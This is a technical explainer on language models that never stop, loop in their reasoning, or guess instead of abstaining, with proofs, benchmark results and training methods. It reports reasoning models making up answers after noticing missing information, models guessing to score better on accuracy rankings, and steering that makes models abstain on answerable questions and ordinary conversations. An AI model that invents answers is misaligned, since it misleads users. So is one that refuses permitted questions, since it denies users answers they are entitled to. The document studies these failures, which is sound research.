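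Some collections of supposedly unfamiliar pictures include objects the classifier knows, which can inflate a detector's miss rate. Removing those pictures by hand from samples of 11 popular collections cut the average miss rate from 23 to 12 per cent. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) warns that tuning a detector on one set of outliers may instead make it look better than it is, and proposes testing it on outliers from a different source.

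A high miss rate therefore proves that a detector has a weakness, but a detector with a low miss rate may still have one. The 65 per cent figure is also not a forecast, because people had once accepted those photographs as members of known classes, which makes them unusually deceptive.

Benchmarks also leave out how often unfamiliar inputs occur in use. With a miss rate of 65 per cent, unfamiliar pictures make up about 7 per cent of those accepted if one input in ten is unfamiliar, but about 41 per cent if half are. A user has to estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs from the pictures the classifier receives, as the food inspector did from her file of old cases.

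## Language models that do not stop: proofs and measurements

A language model resembles the classifiers of the previous section, but it runs repeatedly. It takes the text so far as input and uses softmax to spread probability over its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token marks the end of the text. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The probabilities at each step add up to one, but the probabilities of all finite texts may add up to less than one, with the remainder belonging to texts that never end.

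A language model has a symbol for stopping, so any probability missing from the total over finite texts is the probability that the text never ends. For semimeasures, the missing probability was the probability that the stream stopped.

### A grammar that loses a third of its probability

Take a grammar with a single symbol, which splits into two copies of itself with probability 0.6 and turns into the word "a" with probability 0.4. The text is finished when no symbols are left. The text "a" has probability 0.4, and "a a" has probability $0.6\times0.4^2=0.096$. Let $q$ be the probability that everything that grows from one symbol eventually finishes. Either the symbol ends at once, or it splits and both copies finish:

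$$q=0.4+0.6\,q^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The chance of finishing within one round is 0.4, within two rounds it is $0.4+0.6\times0.4^2=0.496$, and within three it is about 0.548. These probabilities keep rising but never pass 2/3, so the grammar finishes with probability 2/3 and the missing probability is 1/3. Each symbol leaves 1.2 symbols behind on average, so the number of symbols tends to grow. If the chance of a split were one half or less, the grammar would finish with certainty.

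Among symbols whose text finishes, the share that split is $0.6\,q^2/q=0.4$. After normalization, the distribution over finished texts is therefore the same as that of a grammar that splits with probability 0.4 and always stops, so finished texts alone can't distinguish the two grammars. Fitting a grammar to such texts by maximum likelihood, the usual method, always yields one that stops. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to Zhiyi Chi and Stuart Geman.

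### When a model is certain to stop

A model is tight if it stops with probability one. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the text ends at step $t$, given that it hasn't ended earlier. The model is tight exactly when some $p_t$ equals 1 or

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}p_t=\infty.$$

A positive chance of stopping at every step doesn't guarantee that a language model will stop. In one example from Du and colleagues, the chance of stopping is 50 per cent at the first step, then about 27, 12 and 5 per cent, and it continues to shrink exponentially. The finite texts have a total probability of only 0.702. If the chances are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, so the model is certain to stop. But the probability that it is still running after $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$, so the average length of its texts is infinite.

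The model that loses 0.298 is a small recurrent network whose internal numbers grow at every step. Du and colleagues prove that in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these numbers stay within fixed bounds however long the text becomes, provided the number of layers is fixed. The end marker's probability therefore never falls below some positive number $\varepsilon$, and the chance that the model is still running after $n$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

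The theorem puts no useful limit on output length, because $\varepsilon$ can be tiny. If the end marker's score can be 30 below the best score, softmax may give the marker a probability below one in ten trillion. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and a computer can round a small enough probability to zero. The theorem does show that the trouble with real transformers lies in how programs pick tokens and in runs that take too long.

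### How decoding removes the end

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into text. Suppose a model gives "ha" 60 per cent, "ho" 39 per cent and the end marker 1 per cent at every step. If decoding draws tokens at random with these probabilities, the text is certain to end, after 100 steps on average.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "ha" forever. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With $k=2$, "ha" gets 61 per cent, "ho" gets 39 per cent and the end marker gets zero. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent, it drops the end marker too. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves that all three methods can produce endless text from a model that would otherwise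 stop with probability 1. One remedy is to keep the end marker among the candidates at every step.

Here normalization causes the loss, because the 1 per cent of probability discarded at each step contains the model's only chance of stopping.

Lowering the temperature has a milder effect. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before normalizing, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.5, the end marker's probability in the example falls from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, and the average length rises from 100 steps to about 5,100.

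### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and some get stuck repeating it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) appeared in it at least 20 times.

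Every model looped at low temperature, and higher temperatures reduced the looping. The smallest model in one family looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and the largest in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B, trained on the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 per cent of its greedy answers, compared with 4 per cent for QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13 per cent of its answers on the easiest problems and 51 per cent on the hardest.

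Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause, since a perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher. To show how this could work, they trained small networks on walks through a junction with five exits, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training walks, the walker took the correct exit 70 per cent of the time and went back to the start 30 per cent. A network that can't tell the exits apart spreads the 70 per cent over all five, at 14 per cent each. Going back, at 30 per cent, is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding keeps choosing it. Only 5.5 per cent of greedy walks reached the goal, whereas picking an exit at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

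Another experiment produced loops even though the task had no hard step. The network should have treated the five exits as equally likely, but it gave slightly higher probabilities to the same ones on each visit, so greedy decoding kept choosing them. About 44 per cent of greedy walks succeeded, compared with about 99 per cent at temperatures above zero. Randomness solved the problem in this task but only reduced it in a version of the harder task, where outputs at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

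*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits and working through logical paradoxes. At a temperature of 0.6, twelve open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 per cent of these tasks, but on at most 10 per cent of AIME problems. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed models from 2025 since replaced by newer ones, looped on about 5 per cent of LoopBench tasks with reasoning switched on and default settings. Loops of repeated digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.

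These loops often begin at an impasse. The model returns to the same ideas, often writing "But" and "Wait", before it repeats any wording. Once it repeats wording, its attention falls mostly on the repeated text, which makes another repetition more likely. Duan and colleagues find no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But within one family, the looping rates they report fall from 62 to 56 to 50 per cent as the models grow from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. In another family the rates stay near 30 per cent, so greater size may reduce looping only in some kinds of model.

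### Slow runs and stuck runs

A run that exhausts its token budget may be looping or merely slow, and the size of the budget affects which is more likely. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, generated 45,000 answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using three models at a temperature of 0.6 and a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 answers reached the cap, and 25 of those ended in an exactly repeating sequence, so a higher cap would probably not have helped those 25. Such runs were rare but slow, and one model finished 14,989 answers in 31 minutes but took another 40 minutes on the last 11.

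Answers to harder problems are more likely to reach the token limit. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that a cap of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1 per cent of answers on MATH-500, but 7 to 11 per cent on AIME for four reasoning models.

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) capped runs at only 4,096 tokens, which cut off many that were still doing useful work. They asked one model several times for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$. One run gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave 353, which is wrong, after 3,032 tokens, and a third was still testing small primes at the cap. Their statistical model treats the finishing time of a run that reaches the cap as unknown. For every token budget, it predicts the probabilities that a run will be right, wrong or unfinished, which add up to one. Across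 ten models, the weaker ones failed mostly by giving wrong answers, while several stronger ones more often ran out of tokens, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide.

### Halting on signs of doubt

Stopping a run early avoids wasting computation on a loop, but it can also cut off good reasoning. Duan and colleagues tried to predict loops of repeated sentences from a model's internal activations. Their detector gave a warning before 64 to 76 per cent of the loops, but raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal runs.

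*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses ill-posed questions, such as a sum that lacks a necessary number, using only the text that the model writes. Xie, Wang and colleagues compared a model's reasoning about complete school problems with its reasoning about copies that lacked a needed fact, following a method from the test set AbstentionBench. From this comparison they drew 102 phrases that express doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Their stopping rule checks every 250 tokens how often these phrases have appeared.

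One rule compares the count $N_t$ after $t$ tokens with the count that is normal for answerable questions:

$$Z_t=\frac{N_t-t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\,\sigma^2/\mu^3}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the gap between phrases. If both are 500 tokens, four phrases are normal by token 2,000, with a standard deviation of two. Ten phrases give $Z_t=3$. With eight checks and a 5 per cent allowance for false alarms, the threshold is about 2.5, so the rule halts the run.

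The other rule tracks phrases per token and halts when this density passes a level that few answerable questions ever reach. Averaged over 12 models, it did much better than a simple limit on length:

| Question set | Ill-posed, halted by phrases | Well-posed, halted by phrases | Ill-posed, halted by length | Well-posed, halted by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 71% | 5% | 32% | 5% |
| UMWP | 49% | 6% | 9% | 1% |
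| MiP | 73% | 3% | 62% | 21% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 75% | 3% | 40% | 13% |

The phrase rule saved 41 to 70 per cent of the tokens on ill-posed questions. It did worst on UMWP, where many answers ended before the first check. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that new questions resemble those used to set the threshold. Xie and colleagues broke that assumption by setting the threshold on one collection of problems and testing on others, and false alarms stayed low. However, the rule can't detect doubt that isn't stated in the output, and a run stuck on repeated digits contains no phrases expressing doubt.

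### Counting unfinished runs

Suppose two models each attempt 100 questions under the same token cap. Model A gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and leaves 20 unfinished. Model B gets 75 right and 25 wrong.

| Unfinished runs count as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | 70% | 75% |
| excluded | 87.5% | 75% |
| abstentions (+1 for right, −1 for wrong, 0 for unfinished) | 60 points | 50 points |
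| unknown | 70% to 90% | 75% |

Model B wins under the first rule and loses under the next two. Under the last, the ranking is open.

Evaluators often count unfinished runs as wrong. Chen gives them a score of zero, and *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, keeps them in the total. This practice suits a user with a fixed budget, because an unfinished run gives them no answer in time. It can mislead as a measure of ability, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, advises checking how often runs hit the cap and repeating the test with a higher cap if many did.

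Excluding unfinished runs is normalization. It would be fair if they were like the other runs, but harder problems take longer and cause more loops. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) shows how large the bias can be. With a cap of 512 tokens on school mathematics problems, 99.0 per cent of the finished answers were right, compared with 31.8 per cent of those recovered from runs that the cap cut off, so a report that left out the second group would make the model look nearly perfect.

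*Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, scores cut-off replies as unanswered and removes a result from its ranking if cut-offs or overfull contexts affect more than 15 per cent of responses. This rule would exclude Model A, with 20 per cent unfinished. Excluding it prevents a misleading comparison but hides a failure that users would notice. Publishing all three counts along with the cap therefore seems better.

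Treating an unfinished run as an abstention is too generous in most settings. Both avoid a wrong answer, but the unfinished run uses the whole budget and leaves the user unable to tell whether the question was unanswerable or the model was just slow. The zero given to abstentions is much more appropriate for a run that returns "I don't know" after a stopping rule halts it at token 500.

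## Experiments on language models that should say they do not know

Giving 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know" is one case of a more general rule. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer is right with probability $c$ then expects

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering and 0 from abstaining, so answering pays only if $c$ exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is then worth $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points, and one with an 80 per cent chance is worth 0.2. (In 2025 Kalai and colleagues gave the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. Their 2026 version has 3.)

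An equivalent rule gives 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under both rules, "I don't know" is an explicit outcome, and whoever designs the test or the training chooses its value.

### What plain accuracy rewards

Plain accuracy is the case $t=0$, in which errors carry no penalty. Guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and abstaining has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They found that nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined used this grading, which gives no credit for "I don't know".

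Ranking models by accuracy can favor those that guess over those that abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy ranking would leave the precaution out.

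The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. How confident a model should be before answering depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A model that knows the required confidence can adjust to it. If the question omits the penalty, a cautious model scores better than a bold one only when the penalty is high.

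*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that look up documents before answering. It used a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, which makes the confidence threshold for answering 0.8, but deliberately gave the products only the questions and not the scoring rule. This measures how a product behaves by default, which matters to users who never mention penalties. Stating the rule would instead test whether a model can be more careful on request.

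A model could also state its confidence and let the user apply a threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to do this with the reward

$$v-(p-v)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated confidence and $v$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the threshold rule averaged over all thresholds. Suppose $t$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the model's answer counts only if $p$ is at least $t$. Under the version that pays $t$ for abstaining, the average payment is $1-(1-p)^2/2$ if the answer is right and $1/2-p^2/2$ if it is wrong. Doubling these and subtracting 1 gives the reward above. Honesty maximizes it. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right expects 0.36 if it states 0.6 but only 0.27 if it states 0.9.

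### An unknown answer and a question without one

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, even if the model doesn't know it, just as every shredded printout has a digit. Other questions have no answer, so better memory wouldn't help. One asks for the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but doesn't give the initial rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that because of such questions, accuracy can never reach 100 per cent, however capable models become.

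SimpleQA therefore tests whether a model can judge its own knowledge, while the payphone question tests whether it can judge the question. A model may have one ability without the other, and a reward that improves one can make the other worse.

### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is

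$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{abstentions}}.$$

The rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. In spring 2026 the website Live in the Future listed rates of 86 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The three had similar scores on an overall index of ability, so similarly capable models can differ widely in how often they guess. Newer models have since replaced all three.

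GPT-5.5 answered 57 of every 100 questions correctly, and its hallucination rate of 86 per cent applies only to the other 43. It therefore gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.65 for every correct one. Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 instead and concluded that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. Even the corrected ratio is poor where errors are heavily penalized. At a threshold of 0.75, the model would score −54 points per 100 questions, while a model that always abstained would score 0.

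A model can also have a lower hallucination rate without giving fewer wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 10, while another gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. Their rates are 50 and 17 per cent. The first model is still better under every threshold, because it gets twice as many questions right with the same number of errors.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

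AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, mostly tests whether models recognize questions that have no definite answer. It combines 20 datasets, each with answerable and unanswerable prompts. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark's reasons for abstaining: the prompt lacks necessary information, the user's intention is unclear, the model's facts are out of date, the question rests on a false premise, or the answer is unknown or a matter of opinion. A model can abstain in many ways, for example by admitting ignorance or asking for the missing detail, so a second language model judges whether each reply counts as an abstention.

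The benchmark's best-known finding is that reasoning training makes models worse at abstaining. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, attribute this to training that rewards correct final answers to solvable problems, which is the threshold rule with $t=0$.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary instruction-following versions of models from six families. They used 500 prompts from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which removes one necessary number from school mathematics problems. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions did better at abstaining in four of the six families. The reasoning models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their working and then continued working. Li and Gu observed the same in the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Its working mentioned that something was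 missing in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but in 43 per cent of those cases it then made up an answer.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the replies of the 83 who passed an attention check. They recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to write a reply, though their prompt warned that information might be missing.

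### Four ways to train a model to abstain

In 2026, several teams tried to undo this damage with further training. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewarded a model for recognizing unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a fixed partial reward for abstaining on problems too hard to solve. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping soon after noticing a gap. Li and Gu trained on the payphone question alone.

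| Training | Parameters | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 3 billion | 9% to 68% | 49% to 57% |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | up 17.5 points | down 3 points |
| Li and Gu | 4 billion | 47% to 86% | 91% to 87% |

The rows come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The abstract of Tsvilodub and colleagues gives the 17.5-point figure as 14.7 per cent. The experiment of Arora and colleagues is not in the table because it mainly concerned problems that have answers.

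**Abstain-R1.** Liang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They first trained it on 4,600 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. About 30 per cent of the questions in this stage had no answer. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
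|---|---|---|---|
| Question has an answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Question has no answer | | 0 | 0.3, or 1 with the right explanation |

The reward in the first row does the opposite of the threshold rule. Suppose the model can tell that a question has an answer but has only a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Guessing then has an expected reward of 0.01, while admitting ignorance earns −1, so this reward discourages admitting ignorance even more than scoring on accuracy alone does. It trains a model to recognize defective questions, but the model should not be expected to admit when it doesn't know the answer to a sound question, such as the date of someone's birthday.

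Liang and colleagues included the −1 penalty because, without it, the model wrongly abstained on 36 per cent of answerable questions instead of 20 per cent, and its accuracy on them fell from 57 to 46 per cent. With the penalty, training raised accuracy from 49 to 57 per cent, as the table shows. When they left the unanswerable questions out of the training, accuracy reached 67.5 per cent, but the model then abstained on only 4 per cent of unanswerable questions. Learning to abstain therefore reduced the gain in accuracy by about ten points.

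**A stated reward for abstaining.** Arora and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for abstaining and 0 for an error, which is the threshold rule with $c$ in place of $t$. Standard reinforcement learning worked badly with this reward. With $c=0.4$, a model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up abstaining on every training problem, because the training signal shrinks as one response comes to dominate. A model that abstains 99 per cent of the time has few chances to learn that trying would earn more reward.

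Their alternative maximizes

$$(1-c)\ln p_S+c\,\ln(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes impossible, so the model cannot settle into permanent abstention. The price is that it never quite gives up. If it solves a problem in a share $q$ of its attempts, the formula is highest when it always tries a problem with $q\ge c$, and tries any other in a share $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of runs. With $c=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, it should try a quarter of the time, although the threshold rule would have it always abstain.

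Arora and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model for five values of $c$ at once, each with its own instruction, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME problems, the model gave wrong answers in 79.1 per cent of cases when told to always attempt an answer and 8.9 per cent when told to avoid guessing, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures compare two instructions to the same trained model, so they don't show what the training changed.

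They do show how well the model chose when to abstain. Assuming it never abstained under the bold instruction, it solved 20.9 per cent of the problems under that instruction and 17.8 per cent under the cautious one, where it abstained on about 73 per cent. It therefore lost about three correct answers per 100 problems by being cautious, whereas abstaining on the same number at random would have lost about 15. But only two thirds of its cautious answers were right, and with $c=0.8$ answering earns more than abstaining only if more than four fifths of the answers are right. Its average reward was about 0.76, slightly less than the 0.8 it would have earned by abstaining on every problem.

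Caution sometimes improved performance as well. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which uncovering a mine ends the game. They counted a game as a safe fallback if it ended with the board unfinished but no mine uncovered. With $c=0.5$, the success rate was 77 per cent and the error rate was 6 per cent, compared with 67 and 17 per cent for training that rewarded only success.

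**Efficient reasoning.** Tsvilodub and colleagues used the reward

$$0.5+0.5\,a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the model's working, and $k$ is the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by noticing the gap later, but the trained models didn't do this.

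The main benefit was that the working was 44 per cent shorter on average. Rewarding only correct responses also improved abstention, and it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 2 points instead of 3. A plain length penalty shortened the working much more but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

Li and Gu trained a model on a single example, the payphone question. They used two copies of the model and gave one an extra instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. Training used the other copy's own attempts at the question to push its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. Ten updates were enough to produce the figures in the table. The same training achieved nothing when Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the question, so the omission was essential. The example did not have to be mathematical, since short templates about unspecified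 rules and decisions, with no numbers in them, produced most of the gain.

Much of this improvement did not require training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the instruction alone raised the share of correct responses over the whole test from 67 to 82 per cent, and training raised it to 87. On the payphone question, the instruction worked better than training for a version with 1.7 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues found that five worked examples in the prompt raised their original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9 to 59 per cent. These models could already abstain fairly well, and mainly needed a prompt that showed abstaining was allowed.

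### Questions chosen by the testers

More than half of the questions in Li and Gu's test have no answer, which is surely a larger share than most users would ask. The share matters because training improved the model's responses to unanswerable questions but worsened its responses to the rest. If 50 of every 1,000 questions had no answer, the original 4-billion-parameter model would respond correctly to about 884 of the 1,000, and the trained model to about 870. The trained model would give more correct responses only if more than about 8 per cent of questions were unanswerable. This calculation counts a needless "I don't know" as no better than an invented answer, which seems too harsh, but it shows how much an overall score can depend on the mix of questions.

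Testers also decide which questions count as unanswerable. In the human study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, some people filled in missing information with their own assumptions. For example, a person asked "Who is the prime minister?" might reasonably name the one in their own country. A model that knew the user's country would be helpful if it named that country's prime minister, but a benchmark could mark the answer wrong.

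### Does the phrase track uncertainty?

A model rewarded for writing "I don't know" might learn when testers expect the phrase without getting better at judging its own chances. Arora and colleagues report that their model wrote explanations such as "I'm not confident in solving this problem" before abstaining. These explanations are weak evidence that the model can judge its chances, because training rewarded the responses that contained them. The model also abstained on few of the AIME problems that it solved when told to try, which is much better evidence because it compares the abstentions with the model's actual performance.

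For missing information, Li and Gu used a simple classifier to read the internal activations of the 4-billion-parameter model. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.957 in the original model and 0.955 in the trained one. But the share of cases in which the model detected a gap and still made up an answer fell from 43 to 4.5 per cent after training. The training therefore seems to have connected the phrase to information the model already represented.

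But a model can detect from the text alone that a question is missing a number, without estimating its own reliability. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method needs a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain, and that it won't fix factual errors when neither copy signals uncertainty. Their trained model also began to abstain on some hard science questions that do have answers, perhaps because it has trouble distinguishing a fact it doesn't know from one the question left out.

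### Searching for answers that do not exist

A search tool should help a model with facts it doesn't know, but it can't find an answer that doesn't exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without search. Its test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions. Half are unanswerable, including "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could mean the country or the American state.

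Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, while correct abstention on the others fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. Xie and colleagues report these changes relative to the starting values, as a gain of 24 per cent and a loss of 12.8 per cent. Much of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61 to 28 per cent. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7 to 50.2 per cent. The automated judge agreed with human annotators 84 per cent of the time, so a drop of 2.5 points is not strong evidence that search harms abstention in general.

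The clearer result is that abstention depended on which documents the models found. The models abstained on 16 to 20 per cent of unanswerable questions when every relevant document seemed to support some answer, and on 89 to 99 per cent when every relevant document indicated that there was no answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13 to 22 per cent of the search results for unanswerable questions, since people mostly write about what they know. A model that searches again after every empty search may eventually find a page that seems to answer the question.

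Adding ten artificial documents for each question, all stating that the question had no answer, raised abstention by less than 4 points, partly because searches seldom ranked these documents highly. Examples of good abstentions in the prompt worked better, raising correct abstention from 50 to 63 per cent for six of the models while lowering accuracy on answerable questions by about 2 points. After a series of answerable questions in the same conversation, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one.

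### Changing the names in the evidence

A model can also ignore the documents it is given and answer from memory. When asked who runs P&G, it may give a name even if the documents mention only the company's products. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing every person, organization, place and date in the question and documents with an invented one of the same type, then asking again. If the answer comes from the documents, it should change with the replacements. The program does this three times, translates the answers back to the original names and dates, and abstains unless at least two of the three match the original answer.

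In one example, a passage says that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question is what position he played in his final season. The model answers "winger". With invented names in place of Bale's, it gives that answer in only one of three attempts and otherwise replies that the passage doesn't say, so the program abstains.

With GPT-5.1, this method raised abstention from 5 to 70 per cent on FaithEval, a test in which the supplied documents never support an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, it abstained on 0.3 per cent of questions, and accuracy rose from 93.2 to 93.9 per cent. A rival method, which has a model predict whether the documents are sufficient, abstained just as often on FaithEval. However, it also abstained on half the questions in another test, where the documents contained the answers.

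Nguyen and colleagues also report that their method abstained on 71 per cent of 200 especially hard unanswerable cases, compared with 11 per cent for the rival method and 9 per cent for one that checks whether repeated answers agree. They had picked those cases because both of the other methods favoured answering, so those two were bound to score low. The 71 per cent still shows that changing the names catches errors that the other two methods miss.

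The method needs four queries instead of one, and it works only where names matter, so it wouldn't help with the payphone question. It also tests whether an answer depends on the documents, not whether it is true. If a document names the wrong person as head of P&G, the answer still passes because it changes when the names do. If the document names nobody but the model gives the right name from its training, the program abstains. That is the right result for someone checking what a contract says, but unhelpful for someone who only wants the name.

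## Refusing, deferring and asking for help

Answering "I don't know" on a benchmark ends the question, but an agent that says this partway through a task must still choose what to do next. Doing nothing is one of its options, and it also has consequences.

Suppose a software agent has to free space on a server whose disk is almost full, and it finds a large folder. With probability 0.9, the folder holds files the agent knows are disposable, such as old logs. With probability 0.1, it holds something for which the agent's model has no category. Freeing the space is worth 10 points. The agent can delete the folder now. It can wait until morning, which slows the server overnight and loses 2 points. Or it can ask an engineer, which takes up time worth 3 points. If the contents are unfamiliar to the agent, the engineer recognizes them nine times out of ten and frees the space in some other way.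 Otherwise, the engineer approves the deletion by mistake.

Let $v$ be the value of deleting the unfamiliar contents. Deleting is then worth $9+0.1v$, asking is worth $0.99\times10+0.01v-3=6.9+0.01v$, and waiting is worth −2.

| Value of deleting the unfamiliar contents | Delete | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6.9 | −2 |
| −100 | −1 | 5.9 | −2 |
| −1,000 | −91 | −3.1 | −2 |

Deleting is best if $v$ is above about −23, waiting is best if $v$ is below −890, and asking is best in between. If the agent normalized away the 0.1, it would always delete, and if it assumed the worst with no lower bound on $v$, it would always wait. It can do better than either without an exact value for $v$. For example, if it is sure only that $v$ lies between −500 and −50, it should ask.

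Waiting looks safe here only because the worst it can cause is a slow server. If the folder belonged to a database that corrupts itself when the disk fills up, waiting would be the dangerous choice.

### Abstention and refusal

A system abstains because it doesn't know enough, so a missing fact or a clearer question can make the abstention unnecessary. Refusal comes from judging the request to be wrong, so a system can refuse even when it knows the answer and no probability is missing from its beliefs.

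Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for the difference inside three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Lim and colleagues averaged these lists over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones. The result is a direction from "answerable" to "unanswerable".

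They did this for three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, mathematics problems that can't be solved, and questions with a false premise. The three directions were related but far from identical, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.57 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They then computed the single direction that best fits all three, which captures 55 to 67 per cent of their combined squared length.

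Adding this shared direction to a model's activations while it writes makes it abstain:

| Prompts | Abstains normally | Abstains with the direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions that the model had answered | 0% | 78–100% |
| Subjective, ambiguous or fast-changing questions | 0–44% | 88–98% |
| Openings of ordinary conversations | 8–14% | 64–90% |

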